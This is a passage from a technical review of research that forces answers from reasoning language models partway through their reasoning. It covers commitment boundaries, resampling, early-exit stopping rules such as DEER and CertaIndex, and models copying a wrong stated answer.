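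Random sampling of the forced answers can't explain most of these flips. Datta and colleagues set the temperature to 0.6 throughout, but for multiple-choice and numerical questions they record the most probable answer, which is the same every time for a given prefix. A flip on these questions therefore means one more sentence of reasoning changed which answer was most probable. This fits Boppana and colleagues' suspicion that forced answers depend too heavily on what the model is doing at that moment.

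The change may also be tiny. If B overtakes C by moving from 33% to 35%, this counts as the same switch as a move from 1% to 99%. By contrast, the model samples its search queries. Two queries count as the same answer if their embeddings (vectors representing their meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so some switches in that task could be chance rewordings.

The temperature matters more for the reasoning itself. Each trajectory follows one sampled text, and another sample for the same question might contain a different mistake and end with a different answer. Even if the forced answer stops changing at sentence 20, the model could still have reached a different answer had it written something else from sentence 21 on.

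### A sharp rise in confidence

Recording only the leading answer does not show how strongly the model favours it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, but tracked its probability. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

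Their measure, step confidence, is the probability pᵢ of the most likely first token of the answer after sentence i. In an appendix, they instead describe it as the probability of the first token of the model's eventual answer. The two definitions agree once that token is the most likely one. Different answers can share a first token, as 49 and 420 can, so they discard traces where this happens.

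They set a threshold τ halfway between the confidence without reasoning, p₀, and the confidence after all of it, pₙ. Below τ, they say that the model has no guess. Above it, the model has either a mid-guess, which differs from its eventual answer, or its final guess. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The finding is the size of this ratio, since every trace has a largest rise. Confidence at most steps was also close to either its starting or its final level. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the threshold.

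The boundary's position depended more on model family than on task. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for the Gemma model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The difference between models could partly reflect how they write. A model that drafts a whole solution and then checks it would have an early boundary, whether it stored its answer or worked it out again at every cue.

Sentences opened with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so much of what looks like reconsideration happened after the forced answer had settled. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found something similar in 1,000 traces from Qwen3-1.7B. The forced answer was already right before 43% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, and it stayed the same after 97% of those paragraphs.

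### Which traces the boundary describes

Scalena and colleagues drop every trace in which the model answers correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which the reasoning raises the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace must therefore contain a rise of at least 0.5. That rise could still have been gradual, so its sharpness is a real result, but it applies only to the selected traces.

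Datta and colleagues keep all their traces, including many multiple-choice trajectories in which the answer never changes because the model is right from the start. Scalena and colleagues would have removed these, and adding them back would move the average boundary earlier. The two papers therefore can't be compared directly on how early answers settle, and a boundary near the middle in one is consistent with mostly unchanging answers in the other.

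For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, two traces of the same problem typically shared most of their mid-guesses. The median overlap was 0.71 (the number of guesses in both traces divided by the number in either), so these guesses aren't random. The model could be considering the same wrong hypotheses each time, but it could also be copying intermediate results.

### Damaging the text on either side of the boundary

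To test whether the later reasoning matters, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025. They picked a fraction of the numbers at random, changed each by 1 to 5, and forced an answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers in it. In the other, they kept the full text and altered only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives damage before the boundary | Answer survives damage after the boundary |
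|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later steps are epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it. But the comparison is biased towards this conclusion. When they damaged the later text, the model could still read the intact earlier text, which was enough by itself to produce the answer in every trace they kept. When they damaged the earlier text, they had removed everything after it, so the model had no later sentences to help it recover. A fairer test would damage the earlier numbers and leave the rest of the reasoning in place.

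The model evidently also uses the later text when it answers. When half of the numbers in that text were wrong, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs but changed in 28%, even though a sufficient prefix was still there. Undamaged later text usually agrees with what came before.

The test also doesn't distinguish a stored estimate from fresh inference. After the researchers edit a number, the model must reprocess the text from that point, so its internal state changes along with the premises. If 147 becomes 150, a model that stores the quotient before the cue and one that divides when it reads the cue would both get 50.

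### Reading the stage of an answer from the model's state

Scalena and colleagues then trained probes on MATH-500 to recognize the three stages (no guess, mid-guess and final guess) from the model's internal activations at the ends of recent sentences, before any cue. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe signalled a final guess at or shortly after the boundary in 92% of MATH-500 traces and in 69–97% on the other three datasets. Ending the reasoning at the first such signal kept 89% of the full accuracy on MATH-500 and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five signals in a row kept 98% and saved 26%.

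So the state before the cue contains information about whether a forced answer would be final. But the probes predict only this, not the answer itself. A model that has written 147 and is about to divide by 3 could represent that it is nearly finished without yet representing 49, and a probe could learn to detect that. The labels also come from forced answers, so any bias in that method carries over to the probes. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge this and call the cue "a soft intervention" that pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

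### Averages over many traces

When *The Last Word Often Wins* gave a model progressively longer parts of 100 correct solutions, the share of forced answers that were correct rose from 2% with no steps to 5%, 27%, 53% and 77% after one, two, three and four steps respectively, and reached 99% with the complete solution. The average would rise just as gradually if each problem had one sharp jump and the jumps came at different steps.

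Carlon and colleagues obtained a similarly smooth curve for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. The model's accuracy was 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached when allowed to finish.

Replacing the reasoning with equally long reasoning about another question reduced the accuracy of forced answers by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for gpt-oss-20b. Replacing it with shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less. The forced answers therefore depend on what the reasoning says, not just on how many tokens the model processes.

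Changing the instructions can also change how early an answer is available. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to be concise and to prioritize an early usable answer, which raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of this gain came from finishing sooner, but the instruction still added 2.7 points when they compared only pairs of runs that were both unfinished and forced both answers under the same ordinary prompt. So the position of a switch depends partly on how the model organizes its text. For gpt-oss, most of the early advantage of lower effort settings came from finishing sooner.

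A curve can also mislead if it includes only the runs still going at each point, because easy problems tend to finish early and leave the hard ones. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate this effect from changes in the answers themselves. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The runs that continued improved by 8.5 points over that range, but the loss of finished runs, which were mostly correct, lowered the average by 16.8. The falling curve alone could be misread as evidence that further reasoning was turning correct answers into wrong ones.

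### An answer now and the answers to come

Researchers can let the model continue its reasoning many times from the same prefix, without adding a cue, and count how often it reaches each answer. This method, called resampling, requires a temperature above zero.

Resampling and forced answering measure different distributions. With x for the question, r for the reasoning so far and τ for the cue, the forced answer a has probability

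q(a) = P(a | x, r, τ).

The probability that the model eventually answers a is

o(a) = Σ_c P(c | x, r) · P(a | x, r, c),

where the sum runs over every way c in which the reasoning could continue. The second quantity includes work that the model hasn't done yet.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which is only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model started to convert the number to decimal. It later found 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and therefore has 19 binary digits.

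Sentence 13 contained a plan but no new result. A model forced to answer at that point has little to rely on except the earlier argument for 20, whereas one allowed to continue will usually carry out the conversion and find 19. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled, the share of correct outcomes fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, but forced answers did not show this turning point.

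They compared the methods on 20 traces from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. After each sentence, they collected 100 forced answers and 100 complete continuations. For resampling, they compared continuations that kept a sentence with ones where the model wrote something different in its place. Sentences that performed calculations changed the forced answers most. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had the largest effect on eventual answers. We would expect this if forced answers depend on the results already written, while eventual answers also depend on what the model tries next.

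*Thought Branches* (2025) reports that after a researcher replaces a sentence in the reasoning, the model often writes the original idea again a little later, so replacing the sentence once can understate its importance. The paper therefore also measures importance using only continuations in which the idea never comes back.

### How the two can move apart

Zhou and colleagues show that a reasoning trace's chance of ending correctly and the accuracy of an immediate answer are not interchangeable measures. Two traces could each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer in the first trace and lower it in the second.

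They also point out that the chance of an eventually correct answer can't rise or fall on average as the reasoning continues. If 60% of continuations from a prefix end correctly, the percentage one sentence later, averaged over the sentences the model might write next, must also be 60%. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The accuracy of forced answers isn't constrained in this way and can rise steadily, as it did for Carlon and colleagues, because the model keeps adding text that makes the answer easier to give.

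When a forced answer was correct, the model usually gave the same answer after continuing to reason. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct, and let the model continue four times from each. All four continuations kept the answer at 348 of these points. On average, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss.

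They could easily disrupt this agreement by inserting a sentence in which the model seemed to notice an error and announce a specific wrong answer. They did this at 90 of the points. Answers forced immediately after this sentence were right 32.2% of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4% of the time. When the model continued reasoning instead, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence.

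This gives some support to Datta and colleagues' decision to smooth out brief flips, since a forced answer can change completely while the eventual answer barely changes. It also makes individual forced answers poor evidence of belief. The model repeated the planted answer, which was the most recent candidate in the text, when forced to answer immediately, but dropped it when allowed to check.

A model can have more trouble recovering from a wrong answer when it produced that answer itself. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B continue from incorrect prefixes, it recovered in 27–38% of cases, only somewhat more often than the 20–30% when it answered at once. In 36–56% of the continuations, it returned to the original wrong answer.

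### When the outcome depends on a single token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-3.5, a much older model, at every token instead of every sentence. At each position in a greedy answer, they tried every likely alternative token, generated 30 continuations from each, and weighted the outcomes by the tokens' probabilities. This took about a million tokens per answer.

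One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the response, the most likely eventual answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. Tunney was the leading candidate before that token, but the outcome was not yet settled.

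Using a statistical test, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change like this in 30% of algebra word problems and 43% of MMLU questions, but none in a simple coin-flipping task. They suggest the model may effectively be selecting what to say as it produces each token. *Forking Fast* (2026) gets similar estimates from far fewer samples by pooling neighbouring positions. It also finds that, with enough samples, the distribution of outcomes is stable or drifts slowly at almost every position and changes suddenly at a few.

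Resampling measures how much the outcome can still vary, which a single trajectory can't show, but it doesn't directly measure belief either. If a model strongly favours Robin Tunney but has some chance of writing "Mia" and then continuing consistently with that, the resampled distribution reflects both its preference and its tendency to follow its own mistakes.

### How each hypothesis produces a stable trajectory

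Suppose forced answers stop changing after sentence 20. The researcher then knows that the text up to that point is enough for the model to give this answer under this cue, and that no later sentence in this trace changes it. This is useful for saving tokens, but all three hypotheses can account for it.

In the earlier example, the model working out (17 × 6 + 45) / 3 writes that the sum is 147 and then checks the multiplication for ten sentences. If it stored 49 as soon as it wrote 147, the cue will retrieve 49 after each of those sentences. If it stored nothing, it can do the division at each cue, because every prefix still contains 147 and the instruction to divide by 3. Later sentences don't remove earlier premises, so once a model can derive the answer from the text, it will usually remain able to.

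A placeholder answer can be just as stable. The question and the cue are the same at each cut, so if the reasoning adds nothing helpful, the model may keep giving the same guess. Datta and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, suggest that this may be common on questions far beyond a model's ability. The answer never changed in 39.2% of traces, but only 5.2% of all final answers were right, so in at least 34% of traces the answer was constant and wrong. Some of these answers may be confident errors that the model had stored rather than placeholders, but the traces look the same either way.

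A long run of identical answers does not add much evidence. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text, so ten identical answers in a row are closer to one observation than to ten. Once the reasoning states an answer explicitly, the model can copy it at every later cue, so identical answers after that point are especially uninformative about what the model had worked out internally.

For most of Zhou and colleagues' 379 points, the forced answer probably wasn't a placeholder, because a crude guess would seldom match all four fresh continuations on an open-ended mathematics problem. This agreement with resampling can't distinguish a stored estimate from fresh inference, since a model that derives the answer will usually reach it both when forced to answer and when allowed to continue reasoning.

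## Changing the wording of the cue, and stopping on its answer

Every forced answer in an answer trajectory comes from the same cue, so the cue itself may partly explain why the answers stay stable. The most direct check is to keep the prefix fixed and change the cue's wording. If the model's state clearly favours one answer, two reasonable cues should usually both produce it.

Mo and colleagues ran this check on 652 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition mathematics problems. At each cut, they collected one answer with their own cue and another with the cue from CertaIndex, an earlier method for ending reasoning once the answer seems settled. This gave 46,360 pairs of answers, each from the same partial trace with two different cues. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the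 final third.

Over all the pairs, the two cues produced correct answers at rates only 0.9 percentage points apart, so neither cue seems to have been defective. That average covers whole traces, however, and one cue could still have been worse near the start. Mo and colleagues reason that a model with a stable but mistaken belief would give the same wrong value under both cues. They conclude that early forced answers are often placeholders.

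### Whether a stored estimate could change with the wording

A strong stored estimate should produce the same answer when the cue is reworded, but a weak one might not. Suppose that after one cue, a model gives 37 a probability of 34% and 46 a probability of 32%, with the rest spread over many other numbers. If a second cue lowers the probability of 37 by two points and raises that of 46 by two, 46 becomes the leading answer. The recorded answers then differ, though the model had nearly the same preferences both times and may have had them before it read either cue.

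To tell this apart from a placeholder, a researcher would need the probabilities of all the likely answers under each cue. One measure of how far two such distributions differ is the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σₐ | p₁(a) − p₂(a) |,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of answer a under the two cues. In the example, d is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. If one cue instead draws "0" with 90% probability and the other draws the letter D with 90%, and the remaining 10% is the same for both, d is 0.9. Both cases count as one disagreement in the 54%, but only the second suggests that the cue supplied the answer.

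Zhang and colleagues found reversals when they changed the phrases they scored, and these may be of the first kind. For open-ended mathematics, a researcher would have to sample many replies to each cue or score a fixed list of candidates. Mo and colleagues compare single replies. They don't report how often the same cue gives different answers when used twice, which would matter if they sampled the replies.

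The 54% of early pairs that didn't match are still hard to reconcile with a model that has usually settled on an answer within the first tenth of its reasoning. At those cuts, the model may have had a preference, but one too weak to decide the answer under both cues. The 46% that matched don't show that the model had a preference, because two cues can trigger the same default guess or the same short calculation.

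### Wrong answers that stay the same

Mo and colleagues took one set of runs and examined all 134 cases where successive forced answers agreed on a wrong value, to see what the model was repeating. The runs used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, with a limit of 3,072 tokens. Two annotators labelled each case independently.

- In 56.7% of cases, the model had not converged on the answer.
- In 18.7%, the answer was an artifact of the format, such as an option letter for a question without options.
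- In 24.6%, the model had settled on a wrong answer.

As the annotators defined it, the largest group includes both placeholders guessed before any final candidate had formed and intermediate quantities, such as a reply of 147 when the model still has to divide by 3. In a reply of the second kind, the model gives something it has worked out, though not an answer to the question. The annotators judged from the written reasoning, so they could not have noticed an estimate the model hadn't written down. The proportions apply to wrong answers picked out by a short run of agreement, a setting where Mo and colleagues expect unconverged answers to be most common.

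Some of the individual traces are more persuasive than the totals. Problem 320 gives the sine of an angle as 7/25 and asks for the cosine of a related angle, which is −24/25. The model answered 0 at the first cut, after 64 tokens, and at each of the next 26 cuts. It then answered B eight times, although the problem is not multiple choice.

The rest of this trace shows that forced answers can also hide a good estimate, as well as suggest one that isn't there. At the 36th cut, about 2,300 tokens in, the model gave the correct −24/25. It replied with letters at the next 14 cuts, and then gave −24/25 at the last seven. It probably didn't lose the ability to produce the right answer during the 900 tokens after the 36th cut, since its reasoning was moving towards the same conclusion.

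In problem 253, the model had to say what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. It answered "D" at every cut from token 384 to token 1,600, and gave the correct answer, 1/8, only at the final cut. The question had no lettered options, so no one would take D for a belief about the fraction. If it had offered four options, the same run of Ds would have looked like an early and confident decision.

### Using the forced answer to stop

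Reasoning early exit is a practical test of how well forced answers predict where the reasoning will end. A stopping rule monitors the model's reasoning, ends it when it appears sufficient, and uses the forced answer at that point as the final one. Stopping early saves tokens, and it can reduce accuracy only when the forced answer differs from the one the model would have reached by continuing.

Many of these rules require consecutive forced answers to match. CertaIndex, in its default setting, stops once three forced answers in a row are the same and none contains a hedge such as "wait" or "but". Answer Convergence works similarly, and Nguyen and colleagues run it by forcing an answer every 128 tokens and stopping after ten in a row match.

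Other rules look at confidence. DEER waits for words that often mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "wait", and then asks for a trial answer. It scores the answer by the geometric mean of the highest token probability at each of its T positions,

c = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T),

and stops if c is above a threshold. For a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, c is about 0.96, so the model would stop at a threshold of 0.95 and continue at one of 0.97. A further group of rules uses the model's activations, like the trained classifier that Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, run at every token.

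Mo and colleagues tested 3,520 agreement rules by working out where each would have stopped on complete reasoning traces saved from two models on three mathematics benchmarks, with three random seeds each. The rules varied in how many recent answers they compared, what share had to match, how often the model was asked for an answer, and how early it could be stopped. Before looking at the results, they set three standards. The strictest allowed a loss of one percentage point of accuracy and required a token saving of at least 10%, and the loosest allowed a loss of 3.5 points and required a saving of 30%. None of the rules met any of these standards, whereas DEER met all three.

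This total failure depends partly on how they averaged. They gave equal weight to each combination of model, benchmark and seed, though some had only six or eight problems and others had 100. When each problem gets equal weight instead, the best rule that lost no more than one point of accuracy saved 9.1% of tokens, just short of the 10% required. The more robust finding is that the best agreement rule lost more accuracy than DEER for the same token saving. When both saved 28%, the agreement rule lost 6.0 points and DEER lost 0.5. At 33%, they lost 8.3 and 2.0 points.

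### Waiting for more agreement

The obvious remedy is to wait for more matching answers in a row. The next table shows the results when Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 128 tokens and required all the recent ones to match. The second column is calculated from that spacing.

| Matching answers required | Tokens from first to last | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
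|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 256 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 512 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 1,408 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 2,944 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 3,712 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Even after a model had given the same forced answer for 3,712 tokens, it later gave a different one about 7% of the time. The rate may level off there partly because only long traces can contain 30 cuts, and long traces tend to come from harder problems, where the model is more likely to change its answer late.

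The row for twelve answers covers 2,045 stops, of which 216 were premature in this sense. In 155, the forced answer was wrong and the model would have gone on to the right one. In 45, the model would have replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mo and colleagues infer that these stops mostly remove computation that would have corrected the answer. They also point out that the imbalance is partly due to the model's accuracy. Its final answer is right in 93% of its traces, so stopping early has far more chances to lose a right answer than to avoid a wrong one.

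The other 1,829 stops, nearly nine in ten, were on the answer the model eventually gave, so a model that has repeated the same forced answer over 1,400 tokens will usually keep it. Agreement becomes unreliable when the run of matching answers is short or comes early, which is also when stopping would save the most computation. When Mo and colleagues reproduced CertaIndex with its default settings, it stopped in at least 98.7% of traces, and accuracy fell by 56–70 points.

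Those losses depend heavily on the settings. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same research group's approach under its other name, Dynasor, and found that it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy by only two points. Mo and colleagues report a 56-point drop for the same model. The benchmarks differed, but the rule must also have cut the reasoning off much sooner in Mo and colleagues' runs, where it saved 77% of the tokens, compared with 29% in Cheng and colleagues' runs.

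### What DEER's success concedes

DEER and agreement rules both use forced answers, but DEER also uses the probability the model assigns to the answer, which agreement rules ignore.

DEER also differs in when it prompts for an answer, so Mo and colleagues varied the wording and the timing separately. The table gives the smallest accuracy loss, or largest gain, at which each combination could save 10% or 20% of tokens.

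| What the rule uses | Where it asks | Accuracy change at 10% saving | At 20% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mo and colleagues' cuts | −2.7 points | −6.2 points |
| Agreement | DEER's turning points | −3.8 | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Mo and colleagues' cuts | +0.7 | −3.1 |
| Confidence | DEER's turning points | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Stopping on confidence instead of agreement reduced the loss at both sets of cuts, while moving an agreement rule to DEER's turning points increased the loss. Confidence in a forced answer evidently helps predict whether further reasoning would change it.

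This result supports the stored-estimate view. If the cue alone produced the forced answers, there would be no particular reason to expect their probabilities to predict where the reasoning ends. The result suggests that a model's state supports an answer more strongly at some points than at others, and that a cue can reveal this difference. Mo and colleagues come close to saying so when they suggest combining agreement with a signal that reflects "the model's own estimate".

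But confidence doesn't show when the model formed the estimate. Like Scalena and colleagues' probes, DEER may detect only that little work remains. It may also stop where the model has already written its answer and is about to check it, and there the model can be highly confident just by copying that answer. DEER's success is therefore mainly evidence against the placeholder hypothesis, and only for answers given with very high confidence.

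DEER needs a very high threshold. In Mo and colleagues' runs, it lost 0.3 points at a threshold of 0.995, 2.8 at 0.97, 5.9 at 0.95 and 11.4 at 0.90. An average token probability of 0.9 was a poor sign that the reasoning had finished, even though it looks like high confidence.

### A wider audit of stopping rules

Nguyen and colleagues applied ten stopping methods to the same saved traces from five models, on eight benchmarks. On mathematics and science, DEER with a threshold of 0.95 lost between 3 and 12 points compared with full reasoning, which is consistent with the 5.9-point loss Mo and colleagues found at the same threshold. Answer Convergence lost between 3 and 15 points. DEER lost less on four of the five models, so stopping on confidence still did somewhat better than stopping on agreement, though the two rules saved different numbers of tokens.

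Confidence was a much less reliable stopping signal on questions of fact. On two benchmarks for hallucinations and common misconceptions, Qwen3.5-4B was right 56.9% of the time with full reasoning and 52.4% with none. When DEER stopped the reasoning once the model was confident, accuracy fell to 46.5%, lower than with no reasoning at all. Most of these questions call for a letter or a yes or no, and a model can put a high probability on one option without much basis for it.

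In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often models keep reasoning after a researcher closes the thinking section. They searched the final answers for reopened thinking tags and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly 50% of early exits showed one of these signs, and the rate was still substantial later in the trace. In Gemma 4 E4B, the rate peaked at about 20% and then fell almost to zero. Gpt-oss-20b showed almost no signs at any point.

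Counting words is a crude way to detect reasoning, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary answer. Still, the high rates mean that some early answers come from reasoning the model wrote out after the cue. For those answers, we don't need to examine the model's internal state to find new computation. The near absence of such words in gpt-oss-20b doesn't show that it did no new reasoning, since a model can also work out an answer without writing the steps. Nguyen and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens for a final answer, which leaves far more room for written reasoning than Mo and colleagues' limit of 32.

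### Correct answers that become wrong

If forced answers reflected knowledge that builds up during reasoning, their accuracy should rise as the reasoning continues, or at least not fall. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by cutting traces at random places and collecting eight answers at each cut. For example, if the model is right six times out of eight at the first cut, four at the second and seven at the third, accuracy falls only between the first and second cuts, by 25 percentage points. Averaged over all three pairs of cuts, with rises counted as zero, the fall is 8.3 points.

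To allow for falls that occur by chance, they fitted the closest curve that never falls, simulated answers from it, and subtracted the average fall in the simulations. The remaining fall was 1.17 points on average and 3.56 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Later cuts therefore sometimes give worse answers for reasons other than chance, but the effect is small, and accuracy still rises overall with more reasoning.

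In one TruthfulQA trace, the model first considered both A and B correct. It then thought of a possible exception for trade secrets, began to doubt A and finally chose only B. The accuracy of the forced answers dropped at the later cuts and didn't recover. These answers followed a change of mind that was visible in the reasoning.

Other reversals had no such explanation. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 56 reversals from 14 traces in which forced answers kept alternating between right and wrong, using labels that GPT-6 Astra drafted and people checked. The written reasoning kept the same candidate answer in 23 of the reversals and openly switched in only two. They had picked these traces for their instability, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary traces. But in those 23 cases, the forced answers are hard to read as reports of a settled view, since they changed while the model's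 stated position did not. Either the model's preference was changing without the text showing it, or the answer depended on small differences in the text before the cue.

Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judge how well the reasoning before each stop justified the answer after it. Among correct answers, the shortened reasoning scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. Some drop is expected because the text is shorter, but the result suggests that models often reach the right answer before they have written enough to support it. In those cases, the answer must depend partly on a stored estimate, computation at the cue, or luck.

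### Cues that dispute the answer

Mo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, a rule that stops only when two differently worded cues produce the same answer. Cheng and colleagues built a stopping rule on a stricter version of this idea. Whenever the model writes "Wait", they split the reasoning into two branches and add a different cue to each. A neutral cue asks the model to summarize and give the answer, while an adversarial one begins "Wait, I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and asks for the corrected answer.

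They sample four short answers to each cue and calculate two scores. Semantic consistency, SC, compares the two groups of answers. For each distinct answer, it takes the smaller and the larger of its two counts, adds up each kind, and divides the first sum by the second. Confidence stability, CS, compares the average confidence P of the answers to each cue, calculated much as in DEER:

CS = exp( −3 × | P_neutral − P_adversarial | ).

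The model stops when a weighted average of the two, α × SC + (1 − α) × CS, goes above a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95, depending on the model. The weight α is 0.3 or 0.7.

Suppose the model answers 49 four times under the neutral cue, and 49 three times and 52 once under the adversarial cue. Adding the smaller count for each answer gives 3, and adding the larger gives 5, so SC is 3/5, or 0.6. If the average confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.87, CS is about 0.74. With α at 0.7, the combined score is 0.64, and the model keeps reasoning.

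With four answers per cue, a single mismatch prevents a stop, because SC is then at most 0.6 and the combined score is at most 0.88 even with a perfect CS. The two groups of answers must match exactly, but neither has to be unanimous. If each cue produced two answers of 49 and two of 52, SC would still be 1, and an evenly divided model would look stable.

Cheng and colleagues first compared the answers to the two cues over the course of traces on OlympiadBench, a set of very difficult competition problems. The answers converged as the reasoning went on in traces that ended correctly, but kept differing in traces that ended wrongly. As a stopping rule, the method used 30–40% fewer tokens on average than full reasoning, and overall accuracy rose slightly for all three models. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.0%, compared with 74.7% for DEER.

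The comparison probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Cheng and colleagues searched for the best α and threshold, choosing α separately for different models and datasets, and they don't describe using a separate set of problems for the search. Mo and colleagues' results show why a separate set matters. Of the 478 agreement rules that met the strictest standard on their training problems, none met it on the problems they used for selection.

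An answer that doesn't change under the adversarial cue is unlikely to be a crude placeholder, because the cue gives the model a reason and an opportunity to write something else. The model could still have worked the answer out again instead of retrieving a stored one.

An answer that changes is harder to interpret. Because the cue includes a claim that there has been a mistake, a cooperative model may produce a different number even if its state strongly favoured the original one. Zhou and colleagues' planted errors had a similar effect on forced answers. An adversarial cue measures how well an answer withstands a suggestion, which is related to how strongly the model's state favoured that answer but also depends on how readily its output follows claims in the text it is given.

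### Copying an answer from the text

Copying is the most extreme case of accepting what is on the page. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia gave models grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Every step was correct, but the last line stated a wrong answer, so a model that copied that line instead of following the steps would get the problem wrong.

| Model | Copied the wrong answer | Gave the right answer |
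|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The rates come from somewhat different versions of the test, some of which used a more emphatic final line. On the same version, Qwen 2.5 models copied the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Copying clearly decreases with size in this family, but only one model in the study was as large as 32 billion parameters.

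Garcia also varied the steps and the last line independently, and found that the last line affected accuracy far more. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time with wrong steps and a correct last line, but 40% of the time with correct steps and a wrong last line.

The smaller models could use the steps. In a separate test with the answer line removed, accuracy was 58%, compared with 6% from the question alone. When a strongly worded wrong answer was put back at the end, the model followed it 87% of the time. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came last, but in only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

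A forced answer is most likely to be copied when the reasoning has just named a candidate, so copying could explain some of the brief flips in answer trajectories. It can't explain the reversals in Nguyen and colleagues' traces where the written candidate stayed the same. Garcia's result doesn't transfer directly to reasoning models interrupted halfway, because the test used completed solutions with an explicit answer line. But the copying didn't depend on someone else having written the solution, since Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time after its own reasoning.

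### Early commitment while the model is writing

Garcia then asked whether models settle on an answer before working through the steps. Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B each wrote solutions to 200 problems, and Garcia forced an answer after every step. The early commitment ratio is the share of eventually correct answers that the model could already give after the first step. It was 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger one.

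Each figure is based on about four problems, since each model got 2% of the 200 problems right after one step. Accuracy for Qwen 2.5-3B rose to 14% after two steps and 27% after three, and was 56% for complete solutions. Garcia concludes that the models compute their answers as they write rather than fixing them in advance.

The ratio counts only correct answers, so it misses cases where a model settled on a wrong answer after one step and kept it. It also covers only the first step, and only two fairly small models that were not trained for long reasoning. The result is closer to what Datta and colleagues found on numerical problems than to what they found on other tasks, where many trajectories did not change.

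The measurement also relies on forced answers, which is the method in question. If a cue can draw "D" from a model that is close to 1/8, it might also miss a correct estimate after one step. But a wrong forced answer is in one respect more informative than a correct one, which could be either stored or newly computed. When the forced answers are wrong on nearly every problem, and the cue works well on complete solutions, the model probably had no usable estimate of the right answer and couldn't derive one in the computation the cue allowed.

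## How much a model can work out without writing reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model needs written reasoning to solve a problem by making it answer without any. If it succeeds, a correct forced answer halfway through its reasoning could have been computed entirely after the cue to answer. If it fails, something before the cue must have contributed to that forced answer.

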